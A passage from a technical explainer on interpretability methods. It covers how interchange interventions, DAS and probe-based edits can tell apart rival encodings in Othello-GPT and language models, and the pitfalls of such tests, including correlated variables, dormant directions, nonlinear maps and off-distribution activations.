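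Reversing a coordinate's sign can't show whether it holds colour (black or white) or ownership (mine or yours), because the disc changes sides either way, whoever's turn it is. The boards that Hazineh and colleagues swapped can't separate the two encodings either, because both boards follow from the same position and so have the same player to move.

### The same vector on both players' turns

Adding the same vector on both Black's and White's turns can distinguish the encodings. For example, a vector found using only Black's turns might turn a disc black, which also makes it "mine" on those turns. Adding that vector on White's turn should still make the disc black if the network stores colour, but should make it white if the network stores ownership, because "mine" then means white.

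A board with only three discs shows how this changes the legal moves. No real game reaches this position, because the four centre squares are always full, but it's easy to check by hand. D3 is white, B4 is black, and the disc to be edited is on C3, between them. If C3 is black, White can play B3 to trap it against D3, and Black can play E3 to trap D3. If C3 is white, White can play A5 to trap B4, and Black can play D2 to trap C3. There are no other legal moves.

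| Player to move | Disc on C3 before the edit | Legal move before the edit | Predicted after the edit, if the network stores colour | Predicted after the edit, if it stores ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | white | D2 | E3 | E3 |
| Black | black | E3 | E3 | E3 |
| White | white | A5 | B3 | A5 |
| White | black | B3 | B3 | A5 |

Only White's turns separate the candidates. On Black's turns both predict E3, however many positions you test.

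Nanda and colleagues came close to running this test. They fitted one probe per layer to all moves, so their "mine" vector is the same on both players' turns. But neither they nor Li and colleagues report how many of the 1,000 test cases fall on each player's turn, or give separate errors for each player's turns.

The average of 0.10 errors suggests that the vector works on both players' turns. If it worked only on Black's turns, cases on White's turn would keep roughly the 2.72 errors they have with no edit, and with equal numbers of both, the average would be about 1.36. An average as low as 0.10 means that the vector failed completely on at most about 4 per cent of cases. Either it works on both turns or nearly all the test cases have the same player to move. It much more likely works on both, because the cases are partial games that presumably stop at various points. Reporting the errors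 separately for Black's and White's turns would remove the doubt without a new experiment.

An interchange intervention can test the same thing. Suppose Black is to move and C3 is black in the source position, and White is to move in the base position. The intervention replaces only the part of the base activation that describes C3 with the same part from the source. If that part holds colour, C3 becomes black and White should play B3. If it holds ownership, C3 becomes "mine", which now means white, and White should play A5. The source and base need different players to move, because if DAS trains only on pairs with the same player to move, the colour and ownership programs always give the same target and DAS scores them equally.

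Baldwin reports a more drastic edit in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*. Baldwin trained a new network of the same design and fitted linear mine/theirs probes to it, then ran a probe backwards to turn the board from a different game into an activation. This activation replaced all 512 numbers after a given layer. Across about 28,000 such edits, the network did best when the replacement came after layer 4 or 5. In one example after layer 4, it still clearly separated legal moves from illegal ones on the new board.

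An activation built this way represents the board in terms of mine and theirs, and probably contains very little information about whose turn it is. A network that chose moves from colours would need that information, so the activation's success fits ownership better than colour. The evidence isn't conclusive, because later layers can still read from earlier positions in the sequence and may recover the turn from them.

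### Changing only whose turn it is

You can also leave the discs alone and change the turn by reversing P after the network has worked out the board. If the network stores the board as colour, it should now predict the opponent's legal moves, because the colours are the same but the other player is to move. If it stores the board as ownership, later layers can find the legal moves without P, so the prediction shouldn't change.

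| When the edit reverses the turn | If the network stores colour | If the network stores ownership |
|---|---|---|
| before it works out the board | opponent's moves | opponent's moves |
| after it works out the board | opponent's moves | no change |

The timing of the edit matters because a network that stores ownership needs the turn to compute who owns each disc. If you reverse the turn early, the network builds the board with every owner reversed. On the three-disc board with Black to move and a white disc on C3, it would then predict A5, White's move, instead of D2. A network that stores colour would predict A5 too. An early edit can still distinguish the two if you also look at the board inside the network, since reversing the turn should reverse a board stored as ownership but leave a board stored as colour mostly unchanged.

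Cao and colleagues leave it to future work to push the activations towards each kind of illegal move, including moves that only the opponent could make. Nanda had suggested finding a direction for "I am playing White" by subtracting the average of the network's position signals for odd moves from the average for even moves, but did not test this.

Baldwin ran a version of the turn test. Linear probes for the next player's colour were over 99 per cent accurate, and their directions for Black and White were almost exact opposites. In one example, Baldwin added the "Black to play" direction after layer 1 in a position where White was to move. The network then gave high probability to nearly all the right moves for Black, and to two wrong ones. Immediately after the edit, the mine/theirs probes' output was the same as before. Over the next few layers, it changed to an imperfect version of the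 board with the owners reversed.

That rebuilding is what we would expect if the network encodes discs by owner. The edit worked best in layer 1 and needed a larger push in later layers. This also fits, since whose turn it is matters less once the network has sorted the discs by owner. But Baldwin did not compare these large pushes with random ones of the same size, so they may have changed the output just because they were large. The edits also worked poorly in the first few moves of a game.

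*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation* includes such a comparison for a different network, a language model. Steering the model along a direction for turn in its middle layers didn't change the output, while random pushes of the same size disrupted it. The paper concludes that the model doesn't compute its move from that direction. For Othello-GPT, a similar comparison after layer 5 would be the most informative version of the test.

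Baldwin's turn direction also has a rival in step parity, and only positions after a pass can separate the two.

### Comparing whole algorithms

The candidate encodings in the Othello case differ in one variable. Researchers can also use interventions that give different results for each candidate to compare algorithms that reach the same answer through different intermediate steps.

Wu and colleagues studied Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter language model that follows written instructions. They told it to say "yes" if a price fell between a lower and an upper bound and "no" otherwise. Several algorithms can solve this task, and they tested four.

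- One checks whether the price is at least the lower bound, stores the result as a yes/no variable, and deals with the upper bound separately.
- Another stores a yes/no variable for each of the two bounds.
- A midpoint algorithm stores the distance between the price and the middle of the range, and compares it with half the range's width.
- A bracket algorithm stores the range itself and checks at the end whether the price is inside it.

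All four candidates give the same answer to every question, so the model's ordinary answers can't distinguish between them, but swaps can. For example, a base question might have a range of $5 to $7 and a price of $4, which is too low, while the source question has a range of $1 to $3 and a price of $8, which is too high. The right answer to both is "no".

| Variable swapped | Value in base | Value in source | Predicted answer after the swap |
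|---|---|---|---|
| price is at least the lower bound | false | true | yes |
| distance from the middle of the range | $2 | $6 | no |
| the range | $5 to $7 | $1 to $3 | no |

Swapping the lower-bound variable makes the base question pass both checks, because $4 is below $7. The model would then answer "yes", although neither question gets that answer on its own. This would be hard to explain if the model used the midpoint or the bracket algorithm.

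Some source questions can't distinguish the lower-bound algorithm from the bracket algorithm. For example, if the source had a range of $3 to $6 and a price of $9, swapping the range would also produce "yes", because $4 lies between $3 and $6.

Using Boundless DAS, Wu and colleagues found that the algorithms with yes/no variables for the bounds fitted Alpaca well at some layers and positions, while the midpoint and bracket algorithms fitted clearly less well. The good fit also held when they changed the prices and the wording of the instructions. The lower-bound and two-bound algorithms are compatible, since the second only specifies one more of the steps, so both can score highly.

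As with probe accuracies, including cases where the candidates agree raises the wrong candidate's score, so the clearest comparison counts only pairs where the algorithms predict different answers.

More recent work applies the method to other kinds of calculation. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that the language model Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about things that go round in a cycle. To find the month six months after August, for example, a model could count round the twelve months and store the result as 2, or it could add 8 and 6, store 14, and convert that to February. Both routes lead to February, so a swap between two questions about months may not separate them. In principle, moving the stored number into a question about weekdays could separate them, because 14 would mean Sunday and 2 would mean Tuesday if Monday is 1.

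*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) uses a simpler stand-in for the language model to identify cues the language model may rely on. It then uses DAS to test whether swapping those cues changes the language model's answers as the stand-in predicts.

Some candidates fail this kind of test. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a language model stores the carry in column arithmetic as a swappable variable. The digit written in the previous column could be a rival explanation, so the team matched that digit in each pair of problems. For example, 1234 + 1148 and 5631 + 2151 both end in 2, but only the first carries a 1 into the tens column. Copying the second problem's carry of 0 into the first should change only the tens digit of the answer, from 2382 to 2372.

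The team trained Boundless DAS on 1,024 such pairs, tried four layers and two positions in the text, and tested the best choice on 64 new pairs. The swap gave exactly the predicted answer in eight pairs (12.5 per cent) for the fully trained model and in one pair (1.6 per cent) for a version that had only had supervised fine-tuning. This is evidence against a single swappable carry at the layers and positions they tried, but the model may still store a carry at another layer or in a form that a linear swap can't reach.

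### Changing one fact without changing its neighbours

The tests so far check whether an edit changes what it should, but it is just as important to check that the edit doesn't change anything it shouldn't. In one of Baldwin's edits, changing the disc on A1 from white to black also changed B2 to black inside the network, because the probe's directions for the two squares overlap. The network then gave a low probability to a move that should have stayed legal. Its output matched the board it now represented, but not the board Baldwin had intended.

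Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built the *RAVEL* benchmark to measure both sides of this for correlated facts, such as a city's country, language and continent. If you know that a city is in Japan, you also know that it is in Asia, and you can guess that people there speak Japanese.

If you swap part of the activation for "Tokyo" into a run about Paris and then ask the model about Paris, its answers depend on what that part encodes.

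| What the swapped part holds | Country | Language | Continent |
|---|---|---|---|
| country alone | Japan | French | Europe |
| language alone | France | Japanese | Europe |
| all three facts together | Japan | Japanese | Asia |
| nothing the model uses for these questions | France | French | Europe |

You have to ask about language and continent as well as country to tell "country alone" from "all three facts together". *RAVEL* therefore averages two scores: how often the intended fact changes to the source city's, and how often the other facts stay the same. A method that swaps the entire activation would score very high on the first and very low on the second.

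Huang and colleagues compared several ways of finding the right part of the activation in the language model Llama-2-7B. The best was an extended form of DAS that trains its directions to change one fact and preserve the others at the same time. On *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark that covers four tasks and five models, DAS was also best at locating variables, while the components of sparse autoencoders did no better than the individual numbers in the activation.

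A low score for leaving other facts alone may mean that the swapped part holds several facts, or that it holds only the country and the model works out the continent from it in a later layer. In the second case, a clean edit that changes the country to one in Asia would make the model say that Paris is in Asia, which is a correct result of the edit rather than a side effect. Swapping at a later layer, after the model has looked up the continent, could help distinguish the two explanations.

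Baldwin found a similar tie between candidates after deliberately adding a variable to Othello. In 5 million new games, each player preferred moves near one corner of the board and made the preferred move 80 per cent of the time. Probes on a network trained on these games identified a player's preferred corner with up to 99 per cent accuracy. But probes on a network trained on ordinary games reached 93 per cent, because a player who prefers a corner leaves discs there. Either the preference or the layout of the discs could therefore explain most of the probe's success.

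If the direction encodes only the preference, adding it should change which legal move the network ranks highest without changing the network's representation of the board. If it encodes the layout, that representation should change. Baldwin saw some of each result. The edit immediately distorted the board that the probes decoded, and the following layers gradually restored it. When Baldwin added the direction at several layers, the network's top choice moved to the new corner, but its previous top choice still ranked above the other legal moves. A stronger edit made all moves about equally likely, legal or not.

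## When an intervention leaves the question open

Baldwin's corner edits changed both the network's choice of move and the board that the probes decoded, so we can't tell from them whether the edited direction encodes the move or the board. Even an edit that has exactly the effect you predicted can fail to show which variable the network uses. This can happen in several ways, each with a check that reduces the risk.

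### Edits that also move a correlated variable

If two variables are correlated in a probe's training data, the probe usually puts weight on both. Editing along its direction then shifts both, and either shift could be the cause of a change in the output. Mueller and colleagues found such side effects even for concepts that were almost independent in the data.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured how bad the problem is in BERT. They used sentences with a missing verb, such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door". BERT should prefer "locks" to "lock" because the subject, "boy", is singular, even though the nearest noun, "keys", is plural. The intervention is meant to change the number of the subject, and the rival variable is the number of the nearest noun.

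They score an edit on completeness, which is how fully it changes the intended variable, and on selectivity, which is how little it changes the others. (Hewitt and Liang's selectivity is a different measure.) To measure both, they train separate validation probes and apply them to the edited activation. For an edit that replaces one value with another,

completeness = 1 − δ(P̂, P*)

P̂ is the set of probabilities the validation probe gives after the edit, and P* is the set a perfect edit would produce. The distance δ is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two. If you edit "singular" to "plural" and the validation probe gives plural a probability of 0.8, δ is 0.2 and completeness is 0.8. For an edit that erases the variable, P* gives all k values equal probability, and Canby and colleagues multiply δ by k/(k − 1) so that the score still runs from 0 to 1.

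For the variables that should stay the same,

selectivity = 1 − δ(P̂, P)/m

where P is the validation probe's answer before the edit and m is the largest shift possible from there. If the probability that the nearest noun is plural falls from 0.7 to 0.5, δ is 0.2, m is 0.7 and selectivity is 0.71. The overall score, reliability, is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low whenever either one is low.

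A validation probe trained on ordinary sentences could confuse the two nouns just as the original probe does, so Canby and colleagues trained the validation probes on a subset in which the two nouns' grammatical numbers were independent. They left the correlation in the data for the probes that guide the edits, because researchers often can't remove it. The table gives results for BERT's last layer, with each method at the strength that made it most reliable.

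| Edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| replace the value, linear probe | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| replace the value, nonlinear probe (three methods) | 0.73–0.89 | 0.37–0.40 | 0.51–0.55 |
| erase the variable, linear (two methods) | 0.30–0.33 | 0.78 | 0.43–0.46 |

Even the best method shifted the nearest noun's number by more than a quarter of the largest possible amount. For most edit strengths, it also cut BERT's accuracy on the verb from 98.6 per cent to almost zero. This drop would be expected if BERT uses the subject's number, but the edit had also changed the nearest noun's number, so the drop could have come from either. In layers 1 to 9, the methods based on nonlinear probes were the most reliable, so the best method for one layer may be a poor choice for another.

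One of the erasing methods uses the same classifiers as the linear replacement, yet its completeness is 0.33 instead of 1.00. Canby and colleagues suggest that the score is lower because no English sentence has a subject without a number. An erased activation resembles nothing in the validation probe's training data, so errors by that probe may partly explain the low score. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) adds that probes can often read an erased property again in a later layer. So if erasing a variable doesn't change the output, that is only weak evidence that the network doesn't use it.

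Before interpreting a change in the output, it helps to use validation probes to measure what the edit did to the target and to each rival, and to report both. The study covers one model, one task and two yes/no variables, but the check applies to any rival you can label and decorrelate from the target. When the variables are linked by definition, you have to choose what to hold fixed. A disc's colour follows from who owns it and whose turn it is, so an edit that changes ownership must also change the colour or the turn. A perfect ownership edit changes the colour and leaves the turn and the other squares alone, so the colour change shouldn't count against it.

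### Edits through a route the network doesn't use

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, showed that a swap can produce the predicted output through a direction that is idle on ordinary inputs. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x. It has three hidden numbers and one output:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 2h₂ + h₃

The signal travels through h₃ on every input. The output does not depend on h₁, although h₁ always equals x. It would change strongly if h₂ changed, but h₂ is always zero.

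Suppose the base is x = 1 and the source is x = 5, so the hidden numbers are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping h₁ alone gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1. Swapping h₂ alone changes nothing, because it is zero in both. Swapping along the direction halfway between the h₁ and h₂ axes, (1, 1, 0)/√2, does change the output. The weighted sums along this direction differ by 4/√2, so the swap adds 4/√2 times the direction, which is (2, 2, 0). The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, just as it would be if the direction carried the signal.

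A swap can mislead in this way when there is a disconnected direction, which varies with the variable but has no effect on the output, and a dormant one, which could affect the output but doesn't vary. Swapping along their sum takes the difference between source and base from the disconnected direction and writes it along the dormant one. A search such as DAS, which uses only the outcomes of swaps, can find this combined direction. This matters for rival candidates because a network may carry a variable, such as disc colour, that its later layers ignore. A swap of this kind could make the network respond to colour when it normally uses something else.

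Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in the language model GPT-2 Small, using unfinished sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. If a sentence mentions Anna and Paul and ends with "Paul handed a book to", the next word should be "Anna". Earlier work by Wang and colleagues had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to pick the other name. The neurons in layer 8 seemed to contribute little.

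DAS nevertheless found a direction for the position of the name among those 3,072 neurons. The neurons' output weights reduce their values to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the model's output. For comparison, the team also ran DAS on the whole activation after layer 8, to which every earlier layer has added its output. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured in log-odds, and how often the model switched to the wrong name. A reduction of 100 per cent would mean that, on average, the model had no preference between the two names.

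| What the swap replaces | Neurons: reduction | Neurons: switched | Whole activation: reduction | Whole activation: switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the direction DAS found | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| that direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| everything at that place | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The direction found among the neurons loses most of its effect when its disconnected part is removed, and swapping all the neurons at once makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. The direction found in the whole activation keeps its effect in both tests. Something downstream reads every direction in the whole activation, so the team counted the part that the three main name-choosing heads don't read as disconnected. When they replaced the neurons' weights with random numbers, they still found a direction with an even stronger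 effect, so the existence of such a direction depends little on what the neurons had learned.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling this an illusion. They argue that such directions are facts about a network's geometry and that a good method should be able to find them. They also show that the test for a disconnected part can reject the right answer. In the copying network, h₃ carries the signal, but its direction, (0, 0, 1), has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Swapping along the remaining part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

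The same calculation gives 2.6 for the misleading direction, so in this network the test favours the wrong one. Rescaling the remaining part to length 1 brings the output to 5 for both directions, because this network's output depends on only one direction of h, although Wu and colleagues say it would make the result worse for h₃. The test can't pick out h₃ with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that if you rotate the axes of the hidden layer, the misleading direction takes over the role of h₃. For real networks they rely on the boundaries between components, such as neurons and attention heads, which seem to do different jobs.

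The two teams also disagree about the size of the effect. Wu and colleagues regard a switch rate of 4.2 per cent as a failure to find anything, and point out that log-odds can halve without changing any answers, as when a probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. That example is extreme, because GPT-2 typically favours the right name by about 33 to 1. Reducing the log-odds by 46.7 per cent lowers this to about 6 to 1, a real change but not enough to flip the answer. Wu and colleagues have a stronger complaint about a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so it may have learned only to return the source's answer. In the experiment with names, they tested on new names and sentence patterns.

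Wu and colleagues repeated the search and got nearly the same scores, 70 per cent for the whole activation and 4 per cent for the neurons. The teams agree on most of the results, but not on how to check a direction. To check a direction, Makelov and colleagues repeated the swap without the disconnected part, swapped the whole component, and looked at whether ordinary inputs vary along the part that affects the output. Wu and colleagues reject the first of these checks and argue that patterns in the activations alone can't support strong causal claims. They advise training a direction on many examples and testing it on others. Both teams found a direction that works well in the activation between layers, where Makelov and colleagues recommend looking. Searching there and testing on new examples are therefore the least disputed precautions.

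The Othello edits by Li and colleagues and by Nanda and colleagues changed the activation between layers, so this problem is less likely to explain their success.

### Searches that can fit any algorithm

DAS uses a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map, including a nonlinear one. For some candidates, allowing any such map removes the difference you are trying to detect.

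Take the small activation that holds ownership M and turn P. The map

φ(M, P) = (M × P, P)

turns it into colour and turn. It is reversible, because applying it twice gives back M and P. Suppose White is to move in the base position and the disc is mine, so M = +1, P = −1 and the disc is white. The source has a black disc. If you swap the colour coordinate and undo the map, M becomes (+1) × (−1) = −1, so the disc is now "yours", which on White's turn means black. The network then behaves as though it stored colour, although it stores ownership. With this map, a colour program passes every swap, including swaps between Black's turns and White's, which separate the two encodings when the map is linear.

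In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues prove a much more general result. With no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs always give different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
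- The steps of the algorithm can be laid out in the same order as the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the result holds because an activation identifies its input, so the map can act as a lookup table for whatever the algorithm would compute from that input. A swap produces a new combination of coordinates, and the map can send it to any activation that yields the answer the algorithm predicts.

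A proof that such a map exists doesn't mean that training will find it, so Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments. They used reversible neural networks as the nonlinear maps and scored them on new swaps. In one task, the network had to determine whether two pairs of inputs were of the same kind, either both equal or both unequal. With linear maps, the scores for two sensible algorithms dropped sharply in the network's third layer. With nonlinear maps, they were nearly perfect in every layer, and they exceeded 80 per cent even in a network with random weights. The score for a third algorithm, which copies the first input, stayed near 50 per cent with every map. The team attributes this to the limited size of its maps.

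The other task, with two names, used Pythia language models. The algorithm had a single yes/no variable for the order of the names. Nonlinear maps fitted this algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size, which couldn't do the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but the largest map scored almost perfectly at every step. The linear map came close to a perfect score only once training was complete.

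Restricting the map to be linear avoids the theorem, but it assumes that the network stores each variable in its own set of directions, which appears to be false for some variables. If a linear search fails, the network may still use the variable in a nonlinear form, but if you allow nonlinear maps to find it, you can no longer rule anything out. Sutter and colleagues offer no principled way to choose how complex the map may be, and the same problem is unsolved for probes.

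Linear maps can mislead too. *Parasite Features* (2026) gives conditions under which they can combine causally unrelated features into something that imitates the variable a researcher is looking for, and it finds such cases in experiments. The risk is higher with maps more flexible than a rotation, one of which made a subject's gender appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) examines which changes of representation keep a causal abstraction valid, but it takes the abstraction as given, so it doesn't show how to choose between rival abstractions.

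Researchers can check a search by running it with the same kind of map on a copy of the network with random weights. If the score is still high, the map can produce it without anything the network learned. Fitting the rival algorithm with the same map also helps, as does reporting how the scores change as the map gets more complex. Testing on new swaps isn't enough by itself, since the nonlinear maps passed that test in networks that couldn't do the task.

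### Activations the network would never produce

An edit can create an activation that no input produces. The swap in the copying network does this, because its result, (3, 2, 1), has a nonzero h₂. A network's behavior in such a state may be weak evidence of what it does normally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of edit, including DAS swaps, push activations away from the ones the network naturally produces, and that this can switch on hidden pathways.

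If two variables a and b nearly always agree, an edit that could separate them has to change one and leave the other alone, which produces a combination that the network has rarely or never seen. These combinations become rarer as the correlation gets stronger.

You can measure how strange an edited activation is with the Mahalanobis distance,

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

where a is the edited activation, μ the average of the natural ones and Σ their covariance matrix. The distance takes account of which numbers usually move together. Suppose two numbers each have average 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The point (1, 1) has a distance of about 1.0, while (1, −1) has a distance of about 4.5, although neither of its numbers is unusual on its own.

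*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score replies, uses this measure and by default flags edited activations with D above 2. It treats a flagged edit as harmless if it moved the output by less than a tenth of the original difference between the two runs, and as "pernicious" otherwise. A normal activation with 512 numbers typically has a distance of about 23, so unless the distance is rescaled, the cut-off should be set from unedited activations. The "pernicious" label doesn't distinguish misleading edits from informative ones, because an edit that worked as intended would also have a large effect.

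*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) studies this weakness by building cases in which it is known which edits mislead, and scoring detection methods against them. It also describes several ways to limit the problem. One is to train on a loss that reduces the divergence, although this doesn't target the harmful part of it. Another is to train a diffusion model on natural activations and use it to move edited activations back among them. With tied variables this could undo the edit, because the nearest natural activation may be one in which a and b agree again.

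A less drastic precaution is to choose base and source inputs that differ as little as possible, since a swap distorts more when the two activations are farther apart. An even better precaution is to compare the edited activation with a natural one that has the same combination of values. For many edited boards in Othello, you could find another game that reaches the same position with the same player to move, and check that the network makes similar predictions for both.

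A network put into an unnatural state can still produce sensible output. Li and colleagues' edits to Othello-GPT's activations worked as well on boards that legal play can't reach as on boards that it can, which suggests that the model applies the same procedure to both. But an edited activation can be unusual in ways that this result doesn't cover.

### Several copies, several routes

A network may store a variable in more than one place, so editing one copy can fail even if the network uses the variable. Suppose later layers add two copies, both equal to +1. Changing one copy to −1 gives a sum of 0, which favours neither value, and only changing both gives −2. If one copy is stored as ownership and the other as colour, editing either would partly work, and the right conclusion would be that the network uses both encodings.

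Wu and colleagues studied GPT-2's attention heads in the task with two names. A swap in any single head of layer 8 never made the model switch names, but a swap in the heads' combined output did so about 48 per cent of the time. Testing the heads one by one would have suggested that none of them carried the position of the names.

In Othello-GPT, Nanda and colleagues found that editing too few layers doesn't change the predicted moves. They suggest this may be because later layers still read what earlier layers wrote, or because the network repairs its own computation after an edit, as some language models do when researchers disable a component.

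They also found signs that the network has a second way of finding the legal moves. For each position, they looked for the earliest layer at which their linear probes got all 64 squares right. They then applied the network's final output step to every layer, to find the earliest one at which the top N moves were the N legal ones. If the network works out the moves from the board, the probes should succeed at an earlier layer than the one where the legal moves appear. From about move 30, they often didn't, and this became more common as the game went on.

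Perhaps the network doesn't need all 64 squares to find the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues therefore repeated the test, requiring only 90 per cent of the board, and then only the squares that make each legal move possible. The legal moves still often came first. Late in the game, each of the few empty squares is more likely to be a legal move, so a simpler rule may be enough, perhaps one that combines "this square is empty" with something like "its neighbours are mine". The probes also become less accurate near the end, perhaps partly because passes make the parity-based labels wrong.

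The shortcut doesn't entirely replace the network's representation of the board, since edits to that representation still changed the predicted moves after move 30. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network may use simple rules in its early layers and refine the result with the board later. But a successful edit shows only that the board representation can determine the moves at that point in the game. It doesn't show how much the network relies on the representation when nobody edits it, or whether the shortcut uses ownership, colour or neither.

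Researchers can check for redundancy by editing each suspected copy of a variable alone, then all of them together. After removing a variable, they can train new probes on both the edited layer and later ones. For Othello, it would also help to report the results by move number, and to run an edit that starts only after the layer where the right moves first appear. If the predictions still change, the later layers are using the board even though the right moves had already appeared.
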